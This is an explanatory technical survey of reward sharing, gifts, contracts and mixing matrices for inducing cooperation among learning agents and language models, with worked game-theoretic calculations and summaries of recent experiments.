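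Schmid and colleagues proposed a market in which agents buy and sell shares in one another's rewards. Willis and colleagues consider this the method closest to their own, but they object that the agents need to work out a fair price for each share. This is difficult because a share's value depends on whether the trade changes anyone's behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose A buys 30% of B's reward and sells nothing. By cooperating, A would give up 1 and gain only 0.90 through its share of B's reward, so A still defects, and so does B. The share is worth 0.30. If B also buys 30% of A's reward, both agents cooperate and each share is worth 0.90. Neither agent can price its purchase without knowing whether the other trade will go through. Willis and colleagues avoid the problem by having agents give the shares away under a joint agreement.

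### Paying for actions

In 2020, Lupu and Precup studied a more direct kind of transfer, in which an agent can give some of its reward to another agent at any step of a game. The giver needs no one's agreement and can respond to what it has just seen. But giving immediately reduces the giver's own reward, so a selfish agent gives only if it expects to get something back. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, it gets nothing back. Once B has cooperated, A does best to keep its reward, so B, who can foresee this, defects.

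*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) cites a general proof that gifts cannot change the Nash equilibria of a game, so gifts alone cannot make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But some games already have a good equilibrium that agents fail to find, such as the game in the first section where both agents earn most by going left, and gifts might help agents find it.

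*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduced LIO, an agent that learns which of other agents' actions to reward. Its incentive function takes its own observations and the other agents' actions and produces a reward for each of those agents. It adjusts this function by estimating how the rewards will change what the recipients learn to do, and how their new behaviour will affect its own reward from the game. An ordinary learner that treats giving rewards as just another action experiences the loss immediately and the benefit only much later, if at all, whereas an LIO agent includes the later benefit in its calculation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could find that giving the other agent 1.50 for cooperating is worthwhile, because that cooperation brings it 3.

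In LIO, each giver must observe what the others do and have a reasonable model of how they learn. The incentive function determines only what the recipients get, so the budget balances only if the giver loses the same amount. PED-DQN, which Hostallero and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses signals instead of payments. Its agents evaluate one another's behaviour, and each adjusts its own reward based on the evaluations it receives.

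### Signing contracts

A contract removes the giver's temptation to withhold a transfer. Christoffersen and colleagues define a contract as a rule that assigns a transfer to each agent for every combination of situation and actions, with the transfers adding up to zero. One agent proposes the rule, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. The agents can still act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically.

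In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a penalty of more than 1 for defecting against a cooperator makes cooperation dominant. Both agents should accept such a contract, since they earn 3 each with it and 1 each without it. No one pays the penalty when both cooperate. Outcome sharing also leaves each agent with 3, but each transfers 0.90 to the other, which could matter if transfers carry a fee. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that self-interested agents will reach the highest total reward if one agent can propose any contract from a wide enough range, although the proposer may keep the entire gain.

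The table compares the methods. "Observed" refers to what someone must be able to measure for the transfer to work.

| Method | What changes hands | When | Who decides | What must be observed | Budget balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team spirit | A share of every reward | Throughout training | The developer | Team-mates' rewards | Yes |
| Social value orientation | Nothing | Throughout training | The designer | Others' rewards | No |
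| Sharing with neighbours | A share of reward | During learning | Each agent | Neighbours' rewards | Yes |
| Trade in reward shares | A claim on future reward | After a sale | Buyer and seller | The seller's reward | Yes |
| Gifts | Any amount | At any step | The giver | Whatever the giver wants to reward | Yes, if the giver pays from its own reward |
| LIO | A reward for an action | After the action | The giver | Others' actions | Only if the giver bears the cost |
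| Formal contract | An amount fixed by the terms | When the terms apply | The proposer, with everyone's consent | The events named in the terms | Yes |

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts against gifts in five simulated games, with groups of two, four and eight agents and five training runs for each setting. For comparison, they trained selfish agents without transfers and a single controller that chose every agent's actions. In their Prisoner's Dilemma for n agents, each agent earns n if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. In a mixed group, defectors earn n + 1 and cooperators earn nothing. The contract made each defector pay an agreed amount, which the other agents split equally.

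With contracts, groups of all three sizes reached the best possible total, which was 8 per agent in the largest group. Selfish agents and gift-giving agents settled near the mutual defection level of 1 per agent. Gifts could be as large as contract payments, so the amount available does not explain the difference.

Contracts were harder to learn in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if some agents clear waste from a river. Under the contract, the other agents paid an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed. Ordinary training worked well with two agents but less well with four and eight. Agents had to choose contracts before they had learned how to behave under them, so they might reject a contract that looked unpromising at first without learning how well it could work.

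The researchers solved this with a training procedure called MOCA. Agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which ones to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, groups trained this way nearly always did at least as well as the single controller. The exception was a harvesting game with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way.

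These results show the value of commitment, but they make contracts look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers wrote the terms and left the agents to choose only the size of the payment. The contract for Cleanup therefore contained the information that clearing waste is useful, which the gift-giving agents had to discover. The experiment also did not include an arrangement that simply shares outcomes, so we cannot tell from it whether contracts would have outperformed one.

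### Precision against simplicity

Agents who share outcomes decide once, before the game, what fraction of their rewards to transfer, so nobody has to list the useful actions. Willis and colleagues make this their main argument for outcome sharing. A contract over actions may have to cover every combination of actions in every situation. With four agents, five actions each and 100 possible situations, there are 100 × 5⁴ = 62,500 cases, while a mixing matrix for the same agents has 16 entries. Someone who knows the game well enough to identify the few events that matter can write a much shorter contract. In the harvesting game, for instance, someone had to work out a sensible definition of overharvesting, and the contract charges an agent for eating an apple that has fewer than four other apples within a distance of five.

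A simple rule that pays for actions can also reward unhelpful ones. In Cleanup, apples grow when the amount of waste falls below a threshold. Clearing more waste than necessary may not help the group, but it still earns the cleaner a payment. An agent that received a share of the harvest instead would not have this reason to keep cleaning.

Sharing has the opposite defect, since it rewards and punishes agents for results they did not cause. In another of Christoffersen and colleagues' games, several slow cars approach a merge with an ambulance behind them. The ambulance loses 100 for each step it takes to pass, while each car loses only 1 per step. Suppose the ambulance passes 2% of its loss to each car. If a car can save the ambulance one step by delaying itself one step, it avoids a loss of 2 by accepting a loss of 1, so it gives way. Nobody has to write a rule about where each car should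 be. But if a single car holds up the ambulance for ten steps, every car loses 20, including those that made room in time.

The contract in the experiment avoids this by basing payments on the cars' positions. The ambulance pays each car according to how far behind the ambulance it is at the merge, and any car still ahead pays the ambulance. This penalizes the right car, provided that distance is a good measure of which car is in the way.

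For agents that learn by trial and error, undeserved rewards also slow learning. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, point out that if one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, a single team reward cannot show which of them earned it. As a rough calculation, suppose that n agents share equally and that their rewards fluctuate independently by similar amounts. An action that adds 1 to the group's total adds only 1/n to the agent's own objective, while the random variation in that objective shrinks only by a factor of √n. The agent therefore needs about n times as many trials to detect the benefit as it would if the whole benefit appeared in its own reward and it shared nothing.

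The noise doesn't change which action is best, so it is no objection to sharing among agents who already understand the game. But it gives developers a reason to start with little sharing and increase it later, as they did with team spirit. A payment tied to an action avoids most of the noise, because the acting agent's reward depends on little besides that action.

### Contracts between language models

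Recent experiments have tested contracts on language models, which can read and write the terms themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas, each told to maximise its own points. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. Every possible combination of models played three times. In the contract condition, each model proposed a set of payments for particular actions. The models then voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it.

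On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without a contract and 0.80 with one. Contracts also did better than playing the same partner repeatedly, which gave 0.59. When the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common, the average rose to almost 1 with contracts but fell to 0.02 without them.

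Every contract balanced the budget, but the gains were uneven. Gemini without step-by-step reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without transfers, while Claude averaged 0.56.

These dilemmas suited contracts because the players moved once and the games had between 4 and 16 possible outcomes, so a model could write a payment for each one. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a longer game in which two players cross a board of 16 squares. Entering a red or blue square uses up a chip of that color. One player, Red, starts with almost only red chips, and the other, Blue, with almost only blue. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip left over, and nothing if it fails to arrive. On some boards both players need help to reach the goal, and on others only Blue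 does.

The players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but the promises were not binding. The researchers added two main kinds of contract. In one, a player committed to cover specific squares for its partner, and a program enforced the commitment. In the other, a player who reached the goal transferred up to 20 of its points to its partner. The second contract is closer to outcome sharing, although it transfers a fixed sum and does not share chips.

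A points contract can work without specifying any squares. Suppose that Red could finish alone with 70 points, while Blue would score nothing unless Red paid for one square. If Red pays, Red ends with 65 points and Blue with 75. But if Blue has promised to give Red 10 points on reaching the goal, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65, so both do better than they would alone.

Contracts for specific squares gave the clearest improvement. Over all boards and six models, they raised the players' total from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where both players needed help, both finished in 79% of games with a contract, up from 61% without one. On boards where only Blue needed help, however, Blue's average score rose by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. Without a contract, no model found an outcome on these boards that was better for both players than what they could get alone, and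 such outcomes remained rare with a contract.

The agreements also left gaps. When both players needed help, they had to exchange four chips in all, two each way, but a typical contract covered only 2.6 squares, so the players had to arrange the rest as they went along. Specifying actions was a burden even on a board of 16 squares, where the models could not or did not list everything they would need. The points contracts were often one-sided. On 39% of the boards where Red could finish alone, they let only one player receive anything from the other, whereas nearly half of the contracts for squares on those boards divided the squares equally.

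Wyse and colleagues' evidence is limited because most models played each board only once under each kind of contract, always against a copy of themselves, and the models were well behind the strongest available in 2026. Under the contracts for squares, a player that could not supply a promised chip also scored zero. The threat of this penalty may explain part of the contracts' success, and a budget-balanced scheme could not use it because it is a form of money burning.

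### Stated payoffs and trained rewards

Training on a reward changes an agent's parameters over many trials, and the agent needn't understand where the reward comes from. A payoff stated in a prompt works only if the model reads it correctly and chooses to act on it. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) suggests that weak arithmetic may prevent language models from handling such payoffs properly. This problem looks less serious for newer models in small games. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, five of the six models almost always defected when defection earned them more points, and most switched to cooperating once a contract made cooperation more rewarding. The reason they gave most often was maximising their own points.

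The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the six. Without a contract, it cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It sometimes identified the dominant action correctly and then chose at random, on the grounds that it should stay unpredictable. Models also reacted very differently to identical payoffs in the board game. When promises were not binding, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to pay for about 1% of the moves it had promised to cover, and Qwen-3-30B failed to pay for 94%.

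The size of the numbers may matter as well. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change a rational agent's best choice, but Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that scaling does affect how language models behave. In a mixing scheme, the same own weight might therefore produce cooperation when a prompt gives rewards in dollars and defection when it gives them in cents.

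The wording of an agreement can have effects that its payoffs do not explain. Wyse and colleagues also tried contracts in ordinary language, which covered about as many squares as the programmed ones. A separate model reread the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement applied. With these ordinary-language contracts, both players finished in only 46% of games on boards where both needed help, fewer than with no contract. The players proposed about half as many further deals as under programmed contracts, and when they turned one down, they nearly always cited the existing contract as a reason they did not need it.

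Neither experiment trained models on its stated payoffs, so neither can measure how closely the two kinds of incentive agree. They do show that a stated payoff can greatly change a language model's behaviour. But a proof that cooperation is each agent's best choice assumes that agents respond only to payoffs, and these models also respond to how the agreement is written.

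## Calculating how much each agent must share

For agents that do respond only to payoffs, a short calculation gives the amount they have to share. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperating costs an agent 1 and brings the other agent 3. If each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and gives the rest to the other, a cooperator bears only s of the 1 it gives up and receives 1 − s of the other agent's 3. Cooperation pays when

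3(1 − s) > s, or s < 3/4

The other agent's choice does not affect this calculation, so cooperation is dominant whenever s is below 3/4. Willis and colleagues call this limit the self-interest level, the largest weight each agent can keep on its own loss while cooperation is still its best choice. At exactly 3/4 an agent is indifferent, so in practice agents have to stay slightly below the limit.

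Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, leaves the level unchanged. The level is therefore better suited to comparing games than the price of anarchy, which changed in the first section when we subtracted the rewards from 10 instead of 5. Repeating the game a known number of times also leaves the level unchanged. In the last round the agents face the single game, so their earlier actions can't affect how they play it, and the same reasoning then applies to each round before it.

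The level is lower, at 2/3, in two well-known partial dilemmas. In Chicken, each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and leaves the cooperator 1. Defecting is tempting only against a cooperator, where the defector gains 1 and the other agent loses 2. In Stag Hunt, each agent earns 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting is tempting only against another defector, with the same gain and loss. In both games, cooperation is dominant if s < 2(1 − s). Agents have to share more than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although they are tempted less often, because defecting does less harm for each unit gained, so a given share in the victim's payoff does less to deter it.

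### Larger groups

Suppose now that there are n agents, and that cooperating costs an agent 1 and is worth 3 in total to the others. Under equal sharing, each of the others passes on (1 − s)/(n − 1) of its reward to the cooperator. It doesn't matter how the 3 is distributed, since the cooperator gets back the same fraction of it from whoever receives it. Cooperation pays when

3(1 − s)/(n − 1) > s, or s < 3/(n + 2)

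| Agents | Largest own weight | Share for each other agent | Own weight under an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| 100 | 3/102, about 3% | 1/102, about 1% | 1/100 |

In a group of 100, each agent has to give away about 97% of its reward. At the limit, an agent weighs its own reward three times as heavily as any one other agent's, whatever the size of the group. The share it keeps falls as the group grows because it has more agents to share with.

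The result also depends on keeping the total benefit fixed at 3. Sparing a tree in the village forest might work like this, since a larger village divides the same benefit among more people. Publishing useful software is different, because each additional user benefits as much as the first. If cooperation is worth 3 to each of the other agents, the cooperator gets back 3(1 − s) in total, and the limit is 3/4 for a group of any size. Willis and colleagues expect the limit to fall as a group grows, all else being equal, but this holds only if the total benefit of cooperating does not grow fast enough to compensate.

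### Sharing with the agents that matter

Equal sharing makes agents give away more than necessary when each agent affects only some of the others. In a cyclic version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents form a ring, and cooperating gives 3 to the next agent and nothing to anyone else. Equal sharing has the same limit as before, 3/(n + 2), because most of what an agent gives away goes to agents whose choices do not affect it. If each agent instead gives a share only to the agent whose cooperation benefits it, every agent faces the original two-agent calculation, and the limit is 3/4 for a ring of any size. In a ring of a hundred, each agent then needs to give away only 25% of its rewards, instead of 97%.

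When agents may choose different shares for different recipients, their own weights can differ too. Willis and colleagues define the general self-interest level as the smallest own weight in the mixing matrix, made as large as possible. They find it with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. The program chooses the entries of the matrix A and a number z, and makes z as large as it can under these constraints:

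- Every own weight Aᵢᵢ is at least z.
- Every entry lies between 0 and 1, and every row sums to one.
- For every agent i and every combination of choices by the others, agent i's mixed reward from cooperating is at least as high as from defecting.

In the paper's example with three agents and irregular payoffs, three incentives to defect set the limits. If agent 3 defects, agent 1 can gain 7 by also defecting, and the other two each lose 4. If the others cooperate, agent 2 can gain 3 by defecting, which makes agent 1 lose 7, and agent 3 can gain 5 by defecting, which makes agent 1 lose 8. Under equal sharing, agent 1 is the hardest to restrain. It cooperates only if 7s < 8(1 − s)/2, so the level is 4/11, or about 0.364.

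With targeted shares, agents 2 and 3 can give agent 1 more than half of what they don't keep, so restraining it becomes easier. Agent 1's own row then becomes the bottleneck, because it has to restrain both of the others. If all three agents keep g, agent 1 must give at least 3g/7 to agent 2 and 5g/8 to agent 3. Its row sums to one, so

g + 3g/7 + 5g/8 = 1, or g ≈ 0.487

This matches the program's solution. With targeted sharing, each agent can keep nearly half of its reward, compared with just over a third under equal sharing.

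Willis and colleagues give the rewards after sharing as r′ = Tr, where T is the mixing matrix, but this formula omits the transpose discussed in the first section. Without the transpose, some reward can disappear, as one of their own games shows. Agent 1 defects and earns 4, while the other two agents cooperate and earn 1.5 each. Agent 1 keeps 3/11 of its reward and gives 4/11 to each cooperator. Each cooperator keeps 3/11 of its own reward and gives 8/11 to the other cooperator. With the transpose, the agents end with 1.09, 2.95 and 2.95, which preserves the total of 7. The printed formula gives 2.18, 1.50 and 1.50, so 1.82 of the reward disappears. The mistake affects only the printed formula, because the results they report for this game agree with the transpose and their program also uses the columns of T.

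### How the pattern of influence changes the answer

Willis and colleagues built larger dilemmas by having each agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma with several others at once. Each agent makes one choice for all of its games. The table gives the levels for the payoffs used above.

| Pattern of influence | Equal sharing | Targeted sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent affects the next one in a ring | 3/(n + 2) | 3/4 |
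| All agents affect one another equally | 3/(n + 2) | 3/(n + 2) |
| All agents affect one another, near neighbours most | 3/(n + 2) | Falls towards 3/7 |
| One central agent plays with each of the others | 3/(n + 2) | 3/(n + 2) |

In the third pattern, agents sit in a circle and their influence on one another halves with each step of distance. In a large circle, each agent can keep 3/7 of its reward, give 2/7 to each of its two neighbours, and give nothing to the rest. The shares each agent receives from its neighbours are enough to make it cooperate. Sharing only with neighbours can therefore work even when every agent affects every other, as long as the effects fade quickly enough with distance.

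Targeting can't raise the level when all agents affect one another equally, but it can reduce the number of transfers. Each agent can give everything it doesn't keep to a single other agent, as long as each agent also receives from exactly one other. With 100 agents, this takes 100 transfers instead of 9,900.

The pattern with a central agent, which Willis and colleagues call the tycoon, shows that the share of reward each agent keeps does not determine who gets the rest. With ten agents, the tycoon has to give 1/12 of its reward to each of the other nine and can keep 1/4. Each of the others can also keep only 1/4, because keeping more would tempt it to defect. But the tycoon needs only 1/12 from each of them, so each must give the remaining 2/3 of its reward to someone else.

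If it all goes to the tycoon, mutual cooperation gives the tycoon 27 and each of the others 3, the same as without transfers. If the nine split it equally among themselves, the tycoon gets 9 and each of the others 5. Everyone cooperates in both cases. But the tycoon would also earn 9 if everyone defected and nobody shared, so the second arrangement gives it no reason to join. With more than ten agents, the same arrangement would leave the tycoon worse off than if everyone defected.

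A similar surplus arises when one agent's stakes are larger. Willis and colleagues triple one player's rewards in the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, with a tiny adjustment to keep the game a social dilemma under their definition. The general level falls to 1/2, and sharing changes the rewards for mutual cooperation from 9 and 3 to 6 each. They suggest that an extra party, the "lawyer", could hold the surplus and divide it among the agents that cooperated, for example to leave the two with 8 and 4. This would be fairer to the player with the larger stakes, but somebody would have to check who cooperated, and sharing outcomes is attractive partly because it avoids that check.

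The calculation becomes slow for large games without a simple structure. Each agent needs one constraint for every combination of the others' choices, so n agents need n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ constraints, or more than a million for 17 agents. On a laptop, Willis and colleagues' program took 0.02 seconds for a game with 8 agents and 86 seconds for one with 17, so the time grew two- to threefold with each extra agent. If that growth continued, a game with 30 agents would take about five months at a factor of 2.5 per agent, and more than four years at a factor of 3. Its payoffs alone would be a list of around 30 billion numbers.

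A game's structure can make most of these constraints redundant. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas above, cooperating has the same effects whatever the others do, so all of an agent's constraints are identical. Thirty agents then need only 30 constraints, one for each agent, and the main difficulty is measuring how much each agent affects the others.

### Four drivers and a shortcut

A group may get most of the benefit of cooperation well before its agents share enough to reach the best outcome. The Braess network from the first section shows this. The following road times reproduce the 65 and 80 minutes that Gemp and colleagues give for their four drivers. The upper route starts with a congested road, which takes 10 minutes times the number of cars on it, and continues on a road that always takes 45 minutes. The lower route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. A shortcut that takes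 no time leads from the middle of the upper route to the middle of the lower one, so a driver who takes it uses both congested roads and avoids both 45-minute roads.

If all four take the shortcut, each needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who switches to the upper route needs 40 + 45 = 85, which is 5 minutes more, but saves each of the other three 10 minutes on the last road. Under equal sharing, the driver puts a weight of s on its own time and (1 − s)/3 on each of the others' times. Leaving the shortcut pays when

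5s < 30(1 − s)/3, or s < 2/3

A second driver can now switch to the lower route. Switching raises its own time from 70 to 75 minutes and saves the others 30 minutes in total, so the threshold is the same. The two drivers still on the shortcut then need 60 minutes each and the two on the outer routes need 75, for a mean of 67.5 minutes.

The third driver has more to lose. Leaving the shortcut for the upper route takes it from 60 minutes to 75, and it saves only two of the others 10 minutes each. It leaves when

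15s < 20(1 − s)/3, or s < 4/13

The last driver's trip would lengthen from 50 to 65 minutes, and leaving would also save the others 20 minutes, so this driver leaves at the same point. All four trips then take 65 minutes.

These arrangements also have to withstand drivers who want to return to the shortcut. With two drivers on each outer route, one that returns saves 15 minutes and costs the others 20, which pays only if s is above 4/13. With two already on the shortcut, a third saves 5 and costs the others 30, which pays only if s is above 2/3. Having one or three drivers on the shortcut is stable only exactly at a threshold. If one outer route has at least two more drivers than the other, a driver on the fuller route can switch and save time for itself and the others, so no such arrangement is stable. This leaves one pattern for each range of s:

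| Own weight | Drivers on the shortcut | Minutes per driver | Mean | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2/3 | 4 | 80 | 80 | 1.23 |
| Between 4/13 and 2/3 | 2 | 60 on the shortcut, 75 elsewhere | 67.5 | 1.04 |
| Below 4/13 | 0 | 65 | 65 | 1 |

The table covers pure equilibria, in which each driver picks one route instead of choosing at random. Giving away just over a third of the weight removes 12.5 of the 15 wasted minutes. To remove the last 2.5 minutes, each driver must keep less than about 31% of the weight, which is close to the 25% of an even split. Gemp and colleagues' D3C drivers, who adjusted their weights as they learned, also came close to the 65-minute optimum. If sharing has drawbacks, a group might reasonably stop at the middle row, although drivers on the outer routes would then travel 15 minutes longer than the others every day unless they took turns.

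### Sharing as a form of altruism

Equal sharing leads to the same choices as a fixed degree of altruism, so theorems about one apply to the other. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (2013) uses an altruism level α between 0 and 1. A player minimises (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the group's total cost. The total includes the player's own cost, so the player weights its own cost by 1 and each other player's cost by α.

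Under equal sharing, these weights are s and (1 − s)/(n − 1). Dividing both by s does not change which outcomes an agent prefers, and it turns the weight on its own cost into 1. The two objectives therefore rank all outcomes in the same way when

α = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s), or s = 1/(1 + (n − 1)α)

The two games then have the same equilibria. Full altruism (α = 1) corresponds to an own weight of 1/n. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a total benefit of 3, cooperation is dominant when α is above 1/3, whatever the number of agents. In the road network, the thresholds of 2/3 and 4/13 correspond to altruism levels of 1/6 and 3/4.

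The altruists' objectives add up to 1/s times the real total, whereas sharing leaves the total unchanged. The equivalence also doesn't extend to the targeted shares that worked so well in the ring, because an altruist in this model cares equally about everyone else. Some of the theorems that carry over are discouraging. For example, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) showed in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* that greater altruism raises the worst-case price of anarchy in some classes of games.

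Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, proposed a measure that is close to the self-interest level but runs in the opposite direction. They add a fraction a of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest a at which some outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium. Each player then puts a weight of 1 + a on its own payoff and a on everyone else's, which gives the same choices as equal sharing with

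s = (1 + a)/(1 + na)

If the best outcome is unique, the selfishness level is the largest ratio of a player's gain to the group's loss, among all the ways a player could profit by leaving that outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defector gains 1 and the group loses 2, so the selfishness level is 1/2 for any number of agents. Substituting a = 1/2 into the formula gives s = 3/(n + 2), as before. As the group grows, the selfishness level stays the same while the own weight falls from 3/4 to 3%, so we can't judge from either number alone whether cooperation is harder in a large group.

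Willis and colleagues' objection about the source of the extra reward also applies to this definition. However, Apt and Schäfer also describe a designer with a fixed budget, who divides every payoff by 1 + na so that the payoffs add up to the original total. This makes the scheme a form of equal sharing.

More importantly, Apt and Schäfer count a game as solved if it has one good equilibrium, whereas Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be dominant. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0 and no sharing is necessary. But without sharing, an agent that expects the other to defect will also defect, and to rule this out the agents have to keep less than 2/3 of their rewards. The weaker condition may be enough if the agents can talk beforehand and trust what they hear, but strangers who choose only once have more reason to want the stronger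 one.

Sometimes equal sharing cannot meet the stronger condition. In the three-agent game that exposed the faulty formula, the group earns most when exactly one agent defects. With an own weight of 3/5, equal sharing makes each of the three best outcomes an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which agent should defect. Because equal sharing treats all the agents alike, it cannot make defecting dominant for one and cooperating dominant for the others. Targeted shares can do this if the agents first agree on who will defect, but the general level is then only 3/11.

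Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for several games with continuous choices, including the tragedy of the commons and Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. They take this to mean that sharing the group's payoff cannot bring about cooperation. In terms of mixing, however, an infinite level means that only an even split makes the best outcome an equilibrium, because (1 + a)/(1 + na) approaches 1/n as a grows without limit.

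A slightly larger own weight may reduce the group's total payoff only a little. Suppose that each of two agents chooses an effort x, which lowers its own payoff by x²/2 and raises the other agent's by x. The group does best when both choose 1, which leaves each with 0.50. If an agent reduces its effort slightly from 1, its gain is roughly proportional to the reduction, but the group's loss is proportional to the square of the reduction. The ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit, so the selfishness level is infinite. Yet with an own weight of 0.55, each agent chooses an effort of (1 − 0.55)/0.55, or about 0.82, and the agents still get about 97% of the best total.

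### Estimating the level by training agents

All of these calculations start from a table or formula of payoffs. In a Markov game, where play runs over many steps, no one can list every possible way to behave, and cooperation is usually a matter of degree. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* uses a public fund to illustrate the problem of partial cooperation. Each of n players can contribute money, which the fund multiplies by k and divides equally among them. Contributing a dollar changes a player's mixed reward by k/n − s, so it benefits the player if s is below k/n. If there are four players and the fund triples small contributions but only doubles anything above a certain amount, players contribute that amount when s is between 1/2 and 3/4, and everything they have when s is below 1/2.

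Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, took a first step towards extending Apt and Schäfer's measure to Markov games. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level* instead estimates the level for equal sharing by experiment. The researchers first trained agents to maximise only their own rewards, starting with one agent and adding others until the group was complete. They then lowered the own weight in stages and continued training the same agents. They reasoned that if even agents trained to be selfish learned to cooperate at some own weight, cooperation was probably the only stable result at that weight.

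Since no one knew the best possible total, the researchers compared the average total at each own weight with the highest average total they had observed. The estimate is the largest own weight whose total was not significantly lower according to Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference. They made five training runs for each game, with 9,000 episodes at each stage.

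The first game, Commons Harvest, has seven agents who earn 1 for each apple they pick. Apples regrow faster when more of them remain in a patch, and an empty patch never recovers. Even without sharing, groups of two to four agents kept the patches alive. Groups of five or more stripped them, because each picker received the whole apple but bore a smaller part of the future loss as the group grew. The second game, Clean Up, is a seven-agent version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game from the previous section. The table gives the average group totals around the critical point.

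| Own weight | Weight on own reward relative to each other agent's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 1.33 | – | 4,313 |

The researchers estimate the level at between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. Agents could therefore keep about twice the 0.14 they would keep under an even split. By this measure, both games are slightly harder than the seven-agent Prisoner's Dilemma with a total benefit of 3, which has a level of 1/3.

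The estimate for Commons Harvest is based on a near doubling of the total between 0.33 and 0.29. The evidence for Clean Up is weaker. Its total at 0.29 was lower than its best total with a p-value of 0.06, which counted as significant because the researchers used a cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the two games would have had the same estimate, so the experiment does not establish that one needs more sharing than the other.

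These numbers also depend on how well the agents learn and on what they have learned before. The seven agents in Commons Harvest never earned as much together as a single trained agent did alone, so the "cooperative" total is only the best that this kind of training achieved. In a further test, the researchers began with agents that had learned to play alone and had never met others. These groups also learned to cooperate with an own weight slightly above the estimated range, although more slowly. The published levels are therefore better read as what a selfish group needs to start cooperating, and agents in a new group might be able to keep a higher own weight.

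In the same test, groups trained at the estimated level did better than groups trained on an even split. The researchers suggest that an agent can more easily learn which of its actions were useful when it has a larger stake in its own reward. Sharing also allowed agents to specialise in Clean Up, where one trained agent cleaned the river full-time and picked no apples. With an own weight of 0.25, such an agent would still receive an eighth of everything the others picked.

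Sharing did not help in the third game, Externality Mushrooms. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give the eater 1, or green ones, which give 2 split among all five, so an agent seems to lose 0.60 by eating a green mushroom instead of a red one. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and the eater later gains when others eat the additional green ones. The researchers mixed agents that ate more green mushrooms with agents that ate mainly red ones, and found that the greener strategy was generally better even for a selfish agent. The group's total reward was highest when four agents followed the greener strategy and one ate mainly red mushrooms, so the game did not meet their definition of a social dilemma. Agents that began training in the full group ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little, because they failed to learn that eating green ones would benefit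 them many steps later.

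## Checking what budget-balanced sharing can achieve

Agents cannot reach some outcomes whatever shares they choose, and some bad outcomes remain stable however much they share. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) study the first limit in a two-agent game small enough to solve by hand.

### The outcomes two agents can reach

Each agent chooses a contribution between 0 and 1, and their losses are

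f₁ = x₁² + (x₂ − 1)²

f₂ = x₂² + (x₁ − 1)²

A contribution adds to the contributor's own loss and reduces the other agent's. Selfish agents contribute nothing and lose 1 each. The total loss is lowest when both contribute 1/2 and lose 0.50 each, so the price of anarchy is 2.

With loss mixing, agent 1 minimises A₁₁f₁ + A₂₁f₂. The part it can influence is A₁₁x₁² + A₂₁(x₁ − 1)², and this is lowest where its derivative is zero:

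2A₁₁x₁ + 2A₂₁(x₁ − 1) = 0, or x₁ = A₂₁/(A₁₁ + A₂₁)

The same steps for agent 2 give x₂ = A₁₂/(A₁₂ + A₂₂). Each agent contributes the fraction of its total weight that falls on the other agent's loss. Neither agent's choice depends on the other's, so the equilibrium is unique as long as each agent has some weight on at least one loss. For example, if each agent puts a weight of 0.6 on its own loss, each contributes 0.4 and the total loss is 1.04.

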